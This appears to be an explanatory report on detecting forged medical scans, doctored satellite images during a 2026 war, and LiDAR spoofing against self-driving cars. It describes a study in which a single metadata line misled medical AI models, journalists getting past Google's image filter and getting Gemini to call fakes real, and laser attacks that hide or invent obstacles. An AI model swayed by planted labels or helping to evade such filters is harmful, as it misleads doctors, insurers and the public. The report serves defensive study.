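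*CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also focuses on neighbouring pixels. At each point in a CT image, one layer subtracts the central pixel's value from the values around it, multiplies the differences by learned weights and adds them up. The total is zero in a perfectly even area, however bright, so the layer responds to small irregularities rather than overall brightness. Another part of the network uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. In real CT images, most of the energy is in broad waves, and it falls off smoothly towards finer ones. In the generated images, this distribution had streaks and uneven patches that differed from one generator to another.

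To detect a local edit, a detector has to find a small suspicious area. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) built a detector for lung CT scans in which software had added or removed nodules. It cuts each cross-section into small overlapping squares and weights each square by how useful it seems for the decision, then weights the cross-sections in the same way. If any block of 32 cross-sections gets a high score, so does the whole scan. The weights also map where the tampering probably is. Networks that processed the scan as a single volume did much worse, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the edits.

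In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that explains its decisions in words. Their dataset has 30,000 real images, 30,000 with a disease added and 30,000 with a disease removed, and covers chest X-rays, brain MRI and photographs of the retina. Ten image-editing models made the changes. The detector draws a box around the suspicious area, then gives its reasons and its verdict, in that order. The researchers used guidelines from doctors to write the explanations in the training data. These explanations cover noise and edges, anatomy, and whether the disease makes medical sense. For instance, a large brain tumour should usually displace or swell the tissue around it.

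The explanations did not make the verdicts more accurate. A version that answered only "real" or "fake" scored 99.4%, against 99.2% for the full model. The advantage of the explanations is that a doctor can check them, but the boxes were often imprecise. For half of the fakes the model caught, its box and the true box overlapped on at most about a quarter of their combined area. The model may just draw rough boxes, or it may rely partly on traces the editing software left elsewhere in the image, in which case the written reasons would not fully explain the verdict.

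### Accuracy on unfamiliar generators

A forger can use a generator that the detector's developers have never seen. All four projects tried to test this, under quite different conditions.

| Detector | Images tested | Familiar generators | Unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedForensics, Li, Xing and colleagues | Whole fakes, six image types | 91.6% accuracy, 12 generators | 86.6%, one generator, retinal images |
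| CTForensics, Li, Tan and colleagues | CT slices, mostly whole fakes | 100%, one generator | 95.6% average over nine, lowest 80.8% |
| Ordinary network in the same CT test | As above | 99.98%, one generator | 58.1% average over nine, 50% on four |
| MedForge, Chen and colleagues | Local edits, three image types | 99.2%, ten generators | 93.9% on all ten, with four left out of training |
| HexMIL, Pontorno and colleagues | Local edits to lung CT scans | No comparable score | AUC 92.0, average of 12 pairings |

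The ordinary network, a widely used design called ResNet-50, had the largest drop. After training on fakes from one generator, it detected new fakes from that generator almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on fakes from four others. It had learned to recognise traits of that generator's images rather than of synthetic CT images in general. Yet it scored 100% on fakes from a fifth unfamiliar generator, so a good result on a single new generator is weak evidence that a detector will work on the next one.

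The specialised CT detector did much better, but its lowest score, 80.8%, shows a different problem. It usually rated the fakes in that test as more suspicious than real images, but its fixed cut-off misclassified many images. The researchers could see this because they had the correct labels. A hospital facing a new generator would not have them, so it would not know where to move the cut-off.

All of the real CT images in that test came from one collection, while the fakes came from many sources and included edited versions of real scans from elsewhere. The detector might therefore have learned to tell collections of scans apart, as well as to tell real images from fakes. A stricter test would compare each edited scan with its own original. When Li, Tan and colleagues blurred, cropped or compressed the images, or added noise to them, the detector's performance fell by only about one percentage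 point on average.

The MedForensics result is hard to interpret because the new generator also produced a new type of image, wide-angle pictures of the retina. The detector scored 86.6% on these, higher than the 83.4% it scored on X-rays from a familiar generator. On a sample of the familiar images, it scored between 90% and 96%, while a radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist each scored between 68% and 75% in their own fields. One doctor per field is too few for a firm comparison, but the doctors' scores are similar to those in the X-ray studies.

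For MedForge, the drop from 99.2% to 93.9% probably understates the problem. Chen and colleagues left four of the ten editing models out of the training data but tested the detector on images from all ten. If it still caught about 99% of edits from the six familiar models, it caught only about 87% from the other four. False alarms also rose, from under 1% of real images to about 7%. The real images had not changed, so training on fewer kinds of forgery made the detector worse at recognising authentic ones. In a hospital, where forgeries are presumably rare, the extra false alarms could matter more than the missed fakes.

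The researchers also tested the detector on four outside collections, where it scored between 90.7% and 99.6%, with the highest score on a collection that two of them had created. Gemini 3 Pro, given written hints about what to look for, scored 69% on the main MedForge test and between 71% and 91% on the outside collections. A general model may therefore be useful against some forgeries and poor against others, and the user would not know in advance which kind they had.

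The HexMIL score is an AUC (area under the curve), not an accuracy. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered scan a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one, so 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect ranking. Pontorno and colleagues trained the detector on edits from one of four generators and tested it on each of the others. The best competing detector averaged 82.9 in the same test. HexMIL averaged about 85 after training on scans from the 2019 Ben-Gurion software, and between 93 and 97 after training on any of the other three generators. All the scans came from a single public collection, so the test does not show whether the detector would work on scans from another hospital's scanners.

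Developers can update a detector when a new generator appears. Li, Xing and colleagues raised their detector's accuracy on the unfamiliar retinal images by 2.1 percentage points just by adding a few labelled examples to its comparison bank. But developers first need fakes from the new generator, which are easy to get from a popular commercial product and much harder to get from software that a forger keeps private.

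### Signing X-rays at capture

Tordjman and colleagues recommended marking authentic X-rays when they are taken, instead of relying on people or software to recognise fakes later. RSNA describes invisible watermarks that carry ownership or identity data, and digital signatures that the X-ray system attaches automatically and links to the technologist who took the image. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add logs of every transfer and records of how each image has changed.

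As with altered CT scans, a signature check would not depend on how realistic the forgery looked, so it would still work as image generators improved. A wholly synthetic X-ray would fail the check because it would have no valid hospital signature.

But an ordinary picture file sent by email has no signature for the insurer to check, and as long as few hospitals sign their images, the insurer can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud. It could ask the hospital to send the original directly, which would expose many fakes even without signatures. Neither signatures nor direct requests would catch someone with a real fracture who had used the claimant's name at the hospital.

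A written statement of where an image came from is a poor substitute for a signature, especially if an AI model reads it. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to judge real medical images and AI-edited versions of them, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They then changed one line of the accompanying record and left the image alone. When the line named an AI editing tool as the source, accuracy on authentic images fell by 61.1% on average. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, went from accepting 97.6% of the authentic images in one set of chest X-rays to accepting none.

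A reassuring line could also mislead the models, though the effect was smaller. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 19% of the edited X-rays of children when the record gave no source, and 12% when it named a hospital. Telling a model to ignore the line often failed. Chiu and colleagues had more success with a procedure that replaces suspicious entries with "Unknown", asks the model again, and gets a separate verdict from the image alone. Where the text had changed the verdict, this raised MedGemma-27B's accuracy to as much as 99.8%. The procedure removes the influence of the text but does not make a model better at recognising fakes, and many of the models were poor at that even without text. Software should therefore verify a signature cryptographically before the model sees the image, so that the model does not have to judge whether a label is genuine.

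Detectors are still useful for the many X-rays that have no signature, including nearly everything in existing archives, but the consequences of a false alarm depend on how the result is used. Chiu and colleagues point out that wrongly flagging a genuine image in an insurance claim could lead to a long investigation and delay treatment. If the insurer instead used the detector only to decide when to request the original from the hospital, a false alarm would usually cause a short delay, and the claim would not depend on the detector being right.

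## Doctored satellite images in the 2026 Iran war and after

During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, social media users shared many satellite pictures of bombed military bases. Several were real satellite images to which somebody had added damage, so much of what they showed was genuine. An insurer who doubts an X-ray can ask the hospital for the original, but readers had no similar way to check these pictures, because outsiders can't visit the bases and the posts often didn't name the satellite.

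### The radar that was not in Qatar

One widely shared fake came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state. It posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X as proof that an Iranian drone strike had destroyed an American radar in Qatar. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* (2026) dates the case to 28 February 2026 and credits the news agency AFP and Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, with exposing it. Chopra's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026) reported the findings for AFP on 9 March, and the German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2026) added more detail three weeks later.

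The buildings are those of a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, not of any site in Qatar. DW then matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image that a satellite had captured on 10 February 2025. The vehicles were in identical positions in both pictures. Parked cars rarely stay put for long, whereas buildings look much the same for years, so the two pictures almost certainly came from the same capture.

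Somebody made the "after" picture from the "before" picture. Chopra reports that it showed a row of cars parked exactly as in the Google Earth image. A satellite passing over after the strike, more than a year later, would not have photographed the same cars in the same spaces. The age of the "before" picture is not suspicious in itself, because newspapers often take one from an archive.

DW also found errors in how the damage was shown. Buildings changed shape between the two pictures, and some of their lines no longer matched up. ImageWhisperer, an AI-detection tool, flagged repetitive debris and damage inconsistent with how such radars are built. A better generator might not leave these signs, but comparing the cars would have worked however realistic the rubble looked.

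The Tehran Times post had more than 950,000 views by the time DW wrote about it, and Chopra puts the total across social media in the millions. Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, a newsletter from an Indian fact-checking group, says the post passed 950,000 views before anyone had checked it. But DW published that number almost three weeks after AFP's report, so it may include views from people who already knew the picture was fake. View counts also don't show how many people believed the picture was real.

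Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and The New York Times published authentic images of the damage from two satellite operators, Planet Labs and Airbus. According to the US broadcaster NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), the damage did not look like the damage in the fake. The Tehran Times got the country wrong and used an altered picture, but Iran had damaged an American base in the Gulf.

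Someone who heard that the picture was fake might wrongly conclude that the base was undamaged. A checker who asked only whether Iran had hit the base would have found good evidence that it had, and might have accepted the picture as real. A cross-check therefore has to cover the same detail as the claim, in this case the condition of one structure after a particular date.

anlen and Gregory (2026), in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, describe the same confusion across the war as a whole. They work for WITNESS, a human rights group that investigates suspected fakes. They saw people illustrate real events with fake evidence, dismiss genuine evidence as AI, and use technical-looking analyses to discredit accurate reporting.

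### When new images became scarce

Fact-checkers could show that the Bahrain picture had been reused, because the original was still on Google Earth. But they needed a new picture to find out what the strike had done. DW reports that many commercial satellite companies restricted public access to their high-resolution images during the war so that nobody could use them to choose military targets. Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that Planet stopped releasing its Middle East images in the spring at the US government's request.

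Fact-checkers can use an archive to prove that someone reused an old picture, but they need a recent image to see whether a building is still standing. While companies withheld recent images, checkers could identify a fake without being able to tell what had happened. The restrictions had a reasonable purpose, but they left the public with fewer authentic images to compare with the fakes.

Radar satellites filled part of the gap. *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark*, by Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public sources, describes a free tool that estimates damage in Iran and the Gulf from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellite. The satellite sends microwave pulses towards the ground and records the echoes, which carry information about the texture of the surface. The tool then runs a statistical test on the echoes. Sentinel-1 images are much coarser than the best commercial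 photographs. They can support a claim that buildings in an area were damaged, but they probably could not show what happened to a single radar installation.

DW and AFP identified other fakes from the war by the forgers' careless mistakes. A picture of burning oil fields in Qatar had a visible mark from Gemini, Google's AI model, in one corner. In another, several plumes of smoke over a real refinery were at almost the same stage, as if someone had copied one plume. A third had nonsense in place of coordinates. Forgeries without such mistakes would be harder to find, so satellite fakes as a whole may be less crude than the known ones.

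### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to the web version of Google Earth. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026), a product manager at Google, invited users to zoom in on a place and type whatever they wanted to see there. Nano Banana 2, Google's image model, then returned a changed version of the map view on the screen. Horowitz suggested reconstructing Pompeii before the eruption or drawing a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo.

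Whoever made the Bahrain fake had needed several steps to combine a Google Earth image with generated damage. The new feature did it in one. Researchers and journalists immediately tried it on subjects that Horowitz had not suggested:

| Who tested it | What they produced |
|---|---|
| Henk van Ess, open-source researcher | A nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border, a crash in Amsterdam, a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza |
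| NPR | Iran's Kharg Island on fire, a flooded US Capitol |
| BBC Verify | A collapsed Eiffel Tower, Russian tanks in Kyiv, a sinkhole under the Great Pyramid |
| AFP | Explosions in Paris, an Islamic State training camp in Syria |
| Axios | Missile sites in Iran, craters at an American air base |
| Matt Korda | A Russian missile silo beside a real one |

Google said that it prevented the tool from creating images on harmful topics. Van Ess told NPR that the tool had not blocked any of his requests, and Deepfake Watch reports that BBC Verify easily got past the filter.

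Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, saying people had shared screenshots of images that appeared to break its rules. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, writes that users were making images intended as disinformation. But his examples, a nuclear plant in Iran and refugees near the US border, match van Ess's tests, which van Ess had published as a warning. The episode is good evidence of what the tool allowed, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it to deceive people in the day or so it was available.

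Google told Axios that generated images had never appeared in the main Google Earth for other users to see (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026). According to Google's instructions, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, users could save the images only inside their own projects and could not download them. Users could still take screenshots, however, and viewers on social media would see only the screenshot.

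Critics were just as worried about genuine images. Investigators often work out where someone took a photograph by matching its rooftops and roads to Google Earth, then publish a screenshot as proof. In 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry released satellite images about the attack. Bellingcat compared them with Google Earth's archive and showed that they were fabricated. Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran* quotes Van Ess, who considers the date on every image the most valuable part of Google's record, and the Bahrain case also depended on a date.

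A generator inside the same program makes it easier for an official to call a real picture fake. Van Ess pointed out that the official would not need to use the tool, as long as people knew it existed. Axios reported that one popular account on X called the damage to the credibility of satellite imagery immediate and catastrophic. Nobody appears to have measured the damage, and people had been faking satellite images for years before Google's tool. The fear is still plausible, because anlen and Gregory had already seen people dismiss genuine evidence as AI during the war.

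By 7 August, Google had not told Hong whether the feature would return. The company had described the withdrawal as a pause while it worked on stronger safeguards.

### The dispute over the watermark

Google's main defence was SynthID, an invisible watermark that its generators put into the pixels of every image they produce. Software can check for the watermark, and Google told users who doubted an image to try the Gemini app or Lens, its image search tool. The watermark is supposed to survive screenshots and compression, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. AFP had already found it during the war in a fake image of an Israeli-US strike on the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran.

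But Deepfake Watch reports that when van Ess ran his Google Earth fakes through a Google verification tool, it found no watermark. BBC Verify also got Gemini to label its fakes as real. Korda considered Google's assurance disproved.

There are at least two possible explanations. Something may have damaged the watermark between the generator and the test, or the watermark may have been intact and the software's answer wrong. The second is a real possibility with Gemini because, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the app looks for the watermark but also uses its own reasoning to write a reply, so the user doesn't see the test result alone. In July 2026, Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* described Gemini mixing up its results for different items in one conversation. Deepfake Watch does not say how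 many images van Ess and the BBC tested, or what had happened to the files beforehand. The reports therefore show that the check could fail for users, but not how often or at which point.

Deepfake Watch also cites a less convincing failed test. Hive, an AI-detection company, scored one of the fakes 1% for AI-generated video and 0% for deepfake. But the fake was a still image of the ground, and anlen and Gregory point out that most detectors were developed for manipulated faces, not landscapes or damaged buildings. The low scores probably reflect Hive's categories more than the watermark.

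Accounts also differ on whether the images had a visible mark. According to Google's instructions, they all did. Hong reports that they had only invisible digital watermarks, and that a screenshot would lose the original's metadata, the information stored alongside a picture. A screenshot does lose metadata, but that loss would not remove SynthID, which is part of the picture itself.

Even a reliable SynthID check would show only whether Google's AI had generated or edited an image. Google applies the watermark to such images, and Lead Stories notes that Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools. If the check finds the mark, Google's AI almost certainly had a part in the picture, though the change might have been trivial. A picture without the mark could still come from another company's generator. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that people had made some of the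 fakes by hand, pasting signs of damage onto a real image.

Korda doubts that a casual reader would run the check, particularly when social media companies reward outrageous posts. A clear label might not be enough either. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary disclaimers often failed to stop people from following harmful advice from AI. Her research concerned chatbots' written answers, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

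### Detecting a fake from the image alone

Researchers worried about fake satellite images well before the war. In 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and his colleagues generated false views of Tacoma, a city near Seattle. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the team kept Tacoma's street map but made its neighbourhoods look like Seattle or Beijing. They used a GAN, the kind of neural network that the Ben-Gurion researchers had used on CT scans. Their collection of 4,032 real and 4,032 fake images became an early resource for training detectors.

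Later detectors used newer designs, including convolutional neural networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network examines small neighbourhoods of pixels and gradually combines the results. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and compares every patch with the others, which may help it detect distant parts that don't fit together. In a comparison on satellite images, the convolutional network labelled 87.02% correctly and the transformer 95.11%.

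Such scores depend heavily on the test images. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (*GDD*, 2026) reviewed the existing collections and found many fakes with blurred textures, repeated patterns or garbled details. The two largest collections also each took their real images from a single source. A detector trained on such a collection may fail on other images, as some of the CT detectors did with unfamiliar generators.

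| Collection | Real images | Fake images | Main type of fake | Map of the edited area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSI (Zhao and colleagues) | 4,032 | 4,032 | Whole images from a GAN | No |
| DM-AER | 140,000 | 1,000,000 | Whole images from a GAN | No |
| RSFAKE-1M | 500,000 | 500,000 | Images from diffusion models | No |
| FLDCF | 2,846 | 8,350 | Local edits | Yes |
| Oak Ridge prototype | 30 | 30 | Local edits | Yes |
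| GDD | 8,500 | 9,910 | Whole images and local edits | Yes |

Diffusion models, which made the fakes in several of these collections, start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. GDD (Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset) comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It contains real images from six sources and wholly synthetic images from eight generators. Its tests present a detector with real images from an unfamiliar source, fakes from an unfamiliar generator, or both. These conditions matter because a news organisation checking a picture seldom knows which satellite or generator it came from.

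Arndt and colleagues tested five detectors and two programs that locate edits, and found serious failures in current methods. Detectors trained on the older, larger collections did much worse on GDD. Those trained on GDD did best on images from other collections, although RSFAKE-1M is more than fifty times as large. Variety in the training images evidently mattered more than their number.

The Bahrain picture was a genuine view with false damage added, so a checker would have wanted to know which parts were changed. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, built a small test set for locating such changes, with 30 authentic images, 30 altered ones, and a map of the changed pixels for each. They altered ten images by pasting in a random square from elsewhere, ten by pasting in a recognisable object such as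 a car or a building, and ten by using a diffusion model to fill in part of the scene. They have not published detector scores for the set, and recommend it for testing because it is too small for training.

Finding an edit is harder than labelling a whole image, partly because the edit can be small. The smallest pasted squares measured 16 by 16 pixels, and the largest images in the source collection are 4,096 by 4,096. A square that small would cover one part in 65,536 of such an image, so a program that marked every pixel as authentic would miss the edit but still classify 99.998% of the pixels correctly.

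A fairer score takes the area where the program's answer and the true edit overlap and divides it by the total area they cover. When the edit is small, even a slight error in position lowers this score sharply. If the edit is a square 16 pixels wide and the program draws a square of the same size four pixels too far right and four too low, the two squares share 144 pixels and together cover 368, so the score is only 39%. In the sharpest images, 16 pixels correspond to about five metres, roughly the length of a car, so the program would score poorly even though it had found the right car.

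A small edit also leaves less evidence, as with local edits to medical scans, because it may change only a few hundred pixels. If the forger copied an object from elsewhere in the same picture, those pixels came from the same camera on the same day. A genuine satellite image may combine strips from different passes that differ in haze and colour, so a visible seam doesn't prove tampering.

Some editing models redraw the entire picture even when the user asks for a change in one place, and GDD includes such images. The generator may then leave traces across the whole picture, even though the change that matters is in one corner. A detector could correctly classify the picture as AI-generated without showing an analyst whether the crater was new or only the surrounding texture. Buildings in the Bahrain fake may have changed shape as a side effect of such redrawing.

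Automatic detectors can still help a newsroom decide what to examine first. ImageWhisperer gave one of the Qatar fakes a 73% likelihood of being AI-generated, but DW warned that such tools are known for false positives. A reporter did not need the score for that image, because the Gemini mark was visible in the corner.

### Signatures, orbits and other satellites

Provenance records let people check a picture without judging how it looks. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for signed records called content credentials. The record is attached to the file and can show who produced the image, when, and what they did to it afterwards. It also contains a fingerprint of the image, which no longer matches if someone later changes the image, as with a signed CT scan.

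It is hard to decide when to sign a satellite image. The satellite sends raw measurements to a ground station, and the company then corrects for the camera's angle and the shape of the land, balances the colours and cuts the result into pieces. Each step changes the pixels, so a signature from the satellite would match only the raw data, and the company would have to add a signed entry for each step to connect it to the finished picture. That would protect the data from orbit onward, but the satellite would need suitable equipment and a secret key on board, which are hard to add after launch. Signing the finished product is much simpler but protects it only from that point on.

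During the war, one impostor set up an account on X in the name of MizarVision, a real company in Shanghai that analyses satellite images, and posted fakes with the company's logo. MizarVision, which publishes only on Chinese platforms, disowned the account. A digital signature from the company would have helped expose the fakes, because the impostor could copy its logo but could not have produced its signature without its private key.

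A signature would have helped less with the Tehran Times picture. Screenshots carry no content credentials, whether they show a real place or an invented one, and most pictures on social media lack them too. As with hospital scans, a missing signature suggests tampering only where images are normally signed.

The issuer may itself have altered the image. Korda recalls that a Dutch company once sold the Federation of American Scientists a doctored picture of Volkel, an air base in the Netherlands. If the company had signed it, the signature would have been valid and the picture still misleading. Governments have long had sensitive sites blurred or painted over, which at least shows that something is there. Korda worries that they will now ask companies to replace a missile silo with convincing farmland. He thinks foreign military intelligence would not be fooled, but analysts who rely on public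 maps might be.

Checkers can also test whether the satellite said to have taken an image could have seen the place at the claimed time, because published tracking data allow anyone to calculate where most satellites were at a given moment. The shadows should also fit the height and direction of the sun at that time. These checks can expose a false time or location, but an edited copy of a genuine image would pass them, because the satellite really was overhead. They also require a named satellite and a capture time, which social media posts often leave out.

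Images from a different company are better evidence of what is on the ground. After a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, pictures circulated that appeared to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor, a company with its own satellites, told AFP that its images had helped confirm the pictures were fake. In Bahrain, the authentic pictures from Planet Labs and Airbus allowed journalists to describe the real damage as well as reject the false version.

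A comparison is useful only if the images come from independent sources. Two websites that display the same company's image amount to one source, and companies under the same government may all receive the same request to withhold or alter a picture. Korda says it is relatively easy to find an uncensored view of a blurred site on another platform, especially one in a different legal jurisdiction. Timing also matters, because a picture from the day before an attack can't disprove the damage, and one from a week later may show repairs or the effects of a second strike. Other evidence needs the same caution, including the positions that ships broadcast, which people can falsify.

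### Deceived readers and deceived machines

The published accounts of the Bahrain picture are about human viewers. Korda argues that fake satellite images are unlikely to start a war or influence military targeting on their own, but he expects them to cause panic, confusion and rapid changes in public opinion. Africk is somewhat more worried, and told AFP that manipulated images could affect whether a country supports going to war, or move financial markets. Both views are expert judgements, not measurements, and they are compatible because a picture that generals don't believe can still influence voters or investors.

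Armed forces with their own satellites can take their own images, which is probably the main reason Korda is confident about targeting. There is less reason for confidence about aid agencies, insurers or smaller governments that buy all their images.

The risk to an automated system depends on where it gets its images. Bellingcat's damage map uses data from the European Space Agency, so a fake on X would not change its results. To deceive a program like this, an attacker would have to alter the data at the agency, in transit or in the program's own storage. The hospital experiment involved the same kind of access.

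Arndt and colleagues warn in *GDD* that manipulated images could disrupt automated pipelines for tasks such as disaster response and transport planning. Such a pipeline might count damaged buildings and send the totals straight to a relief agency. It would not detect that the cars had not moved in a year unless its designers had programmed it to compare each new image with older ones.

An AI agent that searches the web for news of an attack can be misled in much the same ways as a human reader. It may find the fake before the correction, or mistake several copies of one picture for several sources. It could also ask Gemini about a watermark and get a wrong answer, as the BBC did. But an agent with access to an image archive could make the comparison that exposed the Bahrain picture, if the archive was still open and the agent checked it before acting.

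## Laser sensors on self-driving cars made to miss or invent obstacles

A self-driving car may have only a second or two to decide whether the road ahead is clear, whereas an analyst who doubts a satellite picture can look for an older one. Many of these cars rely on LiDAR (light detection and ranging), a laser sensor that usually sits on the roof. Someone at the roadside can spoof it with false signals, without touching the car, its software or any stored file.

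### How the sensor measures distance

A LiDAR sensor sends out short pulses of infrared light and times how long each one takes to come back. Because the light travels out and back, a pulse that returns after a time t has hit an object at a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away arrives after about 0.2 millionths of a second. The sensor repeats this in many directions, and each echo becomes a point in space. The points form a point cloud, a rough three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, which software searches for the shapes of cars and people.

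In a basic sensor, nothing in a laser pulse identifies its sender. If a flash of the right kind of light arrives at a plausible time, the receiver treats it as an echo of the sensor's own pulse and calculates a distance from it. When a false pulse is stronger than the true echo, the sensor can record the false pulse instead.

An attacker can use false pulses to create points where nothing stands (injection) or to displace the points that belong to a real obstacle (removal). Injection may make a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, while removal may make it hit a real one. The pulses are infrared, which people can't see, so a passenger looking through the windscreen would still see a pedestrian the sensor missed. An attentive human driver would therefore be a safeguard that a driverless taxi lacks.

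### The 2023 removal experiments

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used a laser to remove real obstacles from the point cloud of one sensor model, the Velodyne VLP-16. In stationary outdoor tests, they made a pedestrian walking in front of a parked car disappear. The attack worked from up to 10 metres away, but weakened with distance and in daylight.

The paper's best-known figure, a success rate of 92.7%, comes from tests in which a person drove a car towards a traffic cone at only about 5 km/h, starting 5 metres away. A trial counted as a success if at least 90% of the cone's points disappeared. When the researchers required all of the points to disappear, the rate was 83.6%. They measured missing points and did not test whether driving software would have hit the cone.

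The crash tests took place only in simulation, using Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated car approached a pedestrian or a stationary car at up to 32 km/h. It slowed down and stopped when there was no attack, but continued to accelerate when the obstacle was hidden. It could crash even if the obstacle was hidden for only 40% of the journey.

A car that detects an obstacle late can stop in time only if the remaining distance is greater than v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. At 32 km/h, with firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is about eight metres, so the attacker only has to hide the obstacle until the car is that close. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the target area, but the real laser sometimes left some.

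### Nine sensors and their protections

Almost all earlier laser experiments had used the VLP-16, an old design. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, including several newer ones with features that interfere with spoofing. The sensors were stationary in all the physical tests.

Some newer sensors fire their pulses at random intervals. An attacker can't predict the next pulse, so a false point meant for one distance lands at another. The typical error ranged from 1.5 metres on one sensor to 110 metres on another. Other sensors use pulse fingerprinting. They send a recognisable pattern, apparently a pair of pulses with a particular gap, and reject echoes that don't match. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDAR sensors from interfering with one another, not to keep out attackers.

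The researchers tried to inject points into seven of the sensors. They could draw a shape of their choice, such as a car, only on the VLP-16. Earlier injection studies had assumed that attackers could do this in general, so the results of those studies may not apply to most sensors now on the road.

Sato and colleagues tested how the false points would affect detection software by adding simulated ones to recorded street scenes. A phantom car fooled five detection models in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but the average fell to between 16% and 34% with it. Fingerprinting at its current strength reduced the success of injection by only 3% and that of removal by 63%.

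The software's training data mattered as much as the sensor. The researchers compared versions of one model design, PointPillars, trained on five collections of driving data. Random timing cut the success rate of injection attacks to 10% for the version used in Apollo, but a version trained on nuScenes detected the phantom every time. That version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so it was good at finding mostly hidden cars but easy to fool with a few stray points. The order of vulnerability was roughly reversed for removal attacks. A developer who makes a model more sensitive to protect it against attacks that hide cars may therefore make it more vulnerable to attacks that add phantom ones.

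In a stationary outdoor test, a removal attack that also works against sensors with random timing hid five real cars from Apollo's detection model for more than ten seconds. The researchers then simulated a car running Apollo 7.0 as it approached a stationary saloon at 40 km/h. With three of the four sensors they modelled, including one with random timing, the car crashed in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 metres from the saloon. With the fourth sensor, which had fingerprinting, the car never crashed.

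Even with fingerprinting, the attack had made the detection model miss the obstacle in up to 32% of cases. Sato and colleagues think object tracking prevented the crashes. Tracking software follows each object from one scan to the next, so it doesn't discard a car that the detector occasionally misses. A success rate measured on single scans can therefore exaggerate the danger to a complete vehicle.

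### The test at 60 km/h

Much of the same team then tried the attack on a private test road, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A licensed driver drove a car with a roof-mounted sensor past a pedestrian, who stood two metres from the lane for safety. A roadside attack device tracked the car automatically from up to 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured the results over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian.

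The researchers used two newer sensors. They ran the Livox Horizon with its manufacturer's detection software. They ran the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, with a detection model from Apollo 6.0 and used a version of the attack designed to get past the fingerprinting. The table gives the share of scans in which the software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h, while the figures without an attack are not broken down by speed.

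| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The paper's main claim, a success rate of at least 96%, applies to the Horizon at distances of 20 metres or more. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so it could not stop in time if it first detected the pedestrian closer than that. The result is strong because, without the attack, the same software found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 metres. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

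The AT128 result is weaker than it first appears, because between 20 and 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian in half of the scans with or without the attack. This makes it hard to say what the attack added at that range. The attack clearly worked at longer distances, where it took away the early warning that would let a car slow down gently.

In a separate test at much lower speeds, software did control the vehicle. The researchers used a small electric vehicle with an older Velodyne sensor and Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack hid the inflatable car, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a fake wall injected by the attack and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

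No test used a car driving itself at high speed. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speeds is very likely feasible, and they see no major technical obstacle to an attack on a public road, although their equipment was expensive. They also assumed a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo use proprietary sensors that the team could not buy, and these may have their own protections. Before publishing, the researchers warned companies that use LiDAR. None of the teams discussed here describe an attack by anyone other than researchers.

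### Mirrors and gaps

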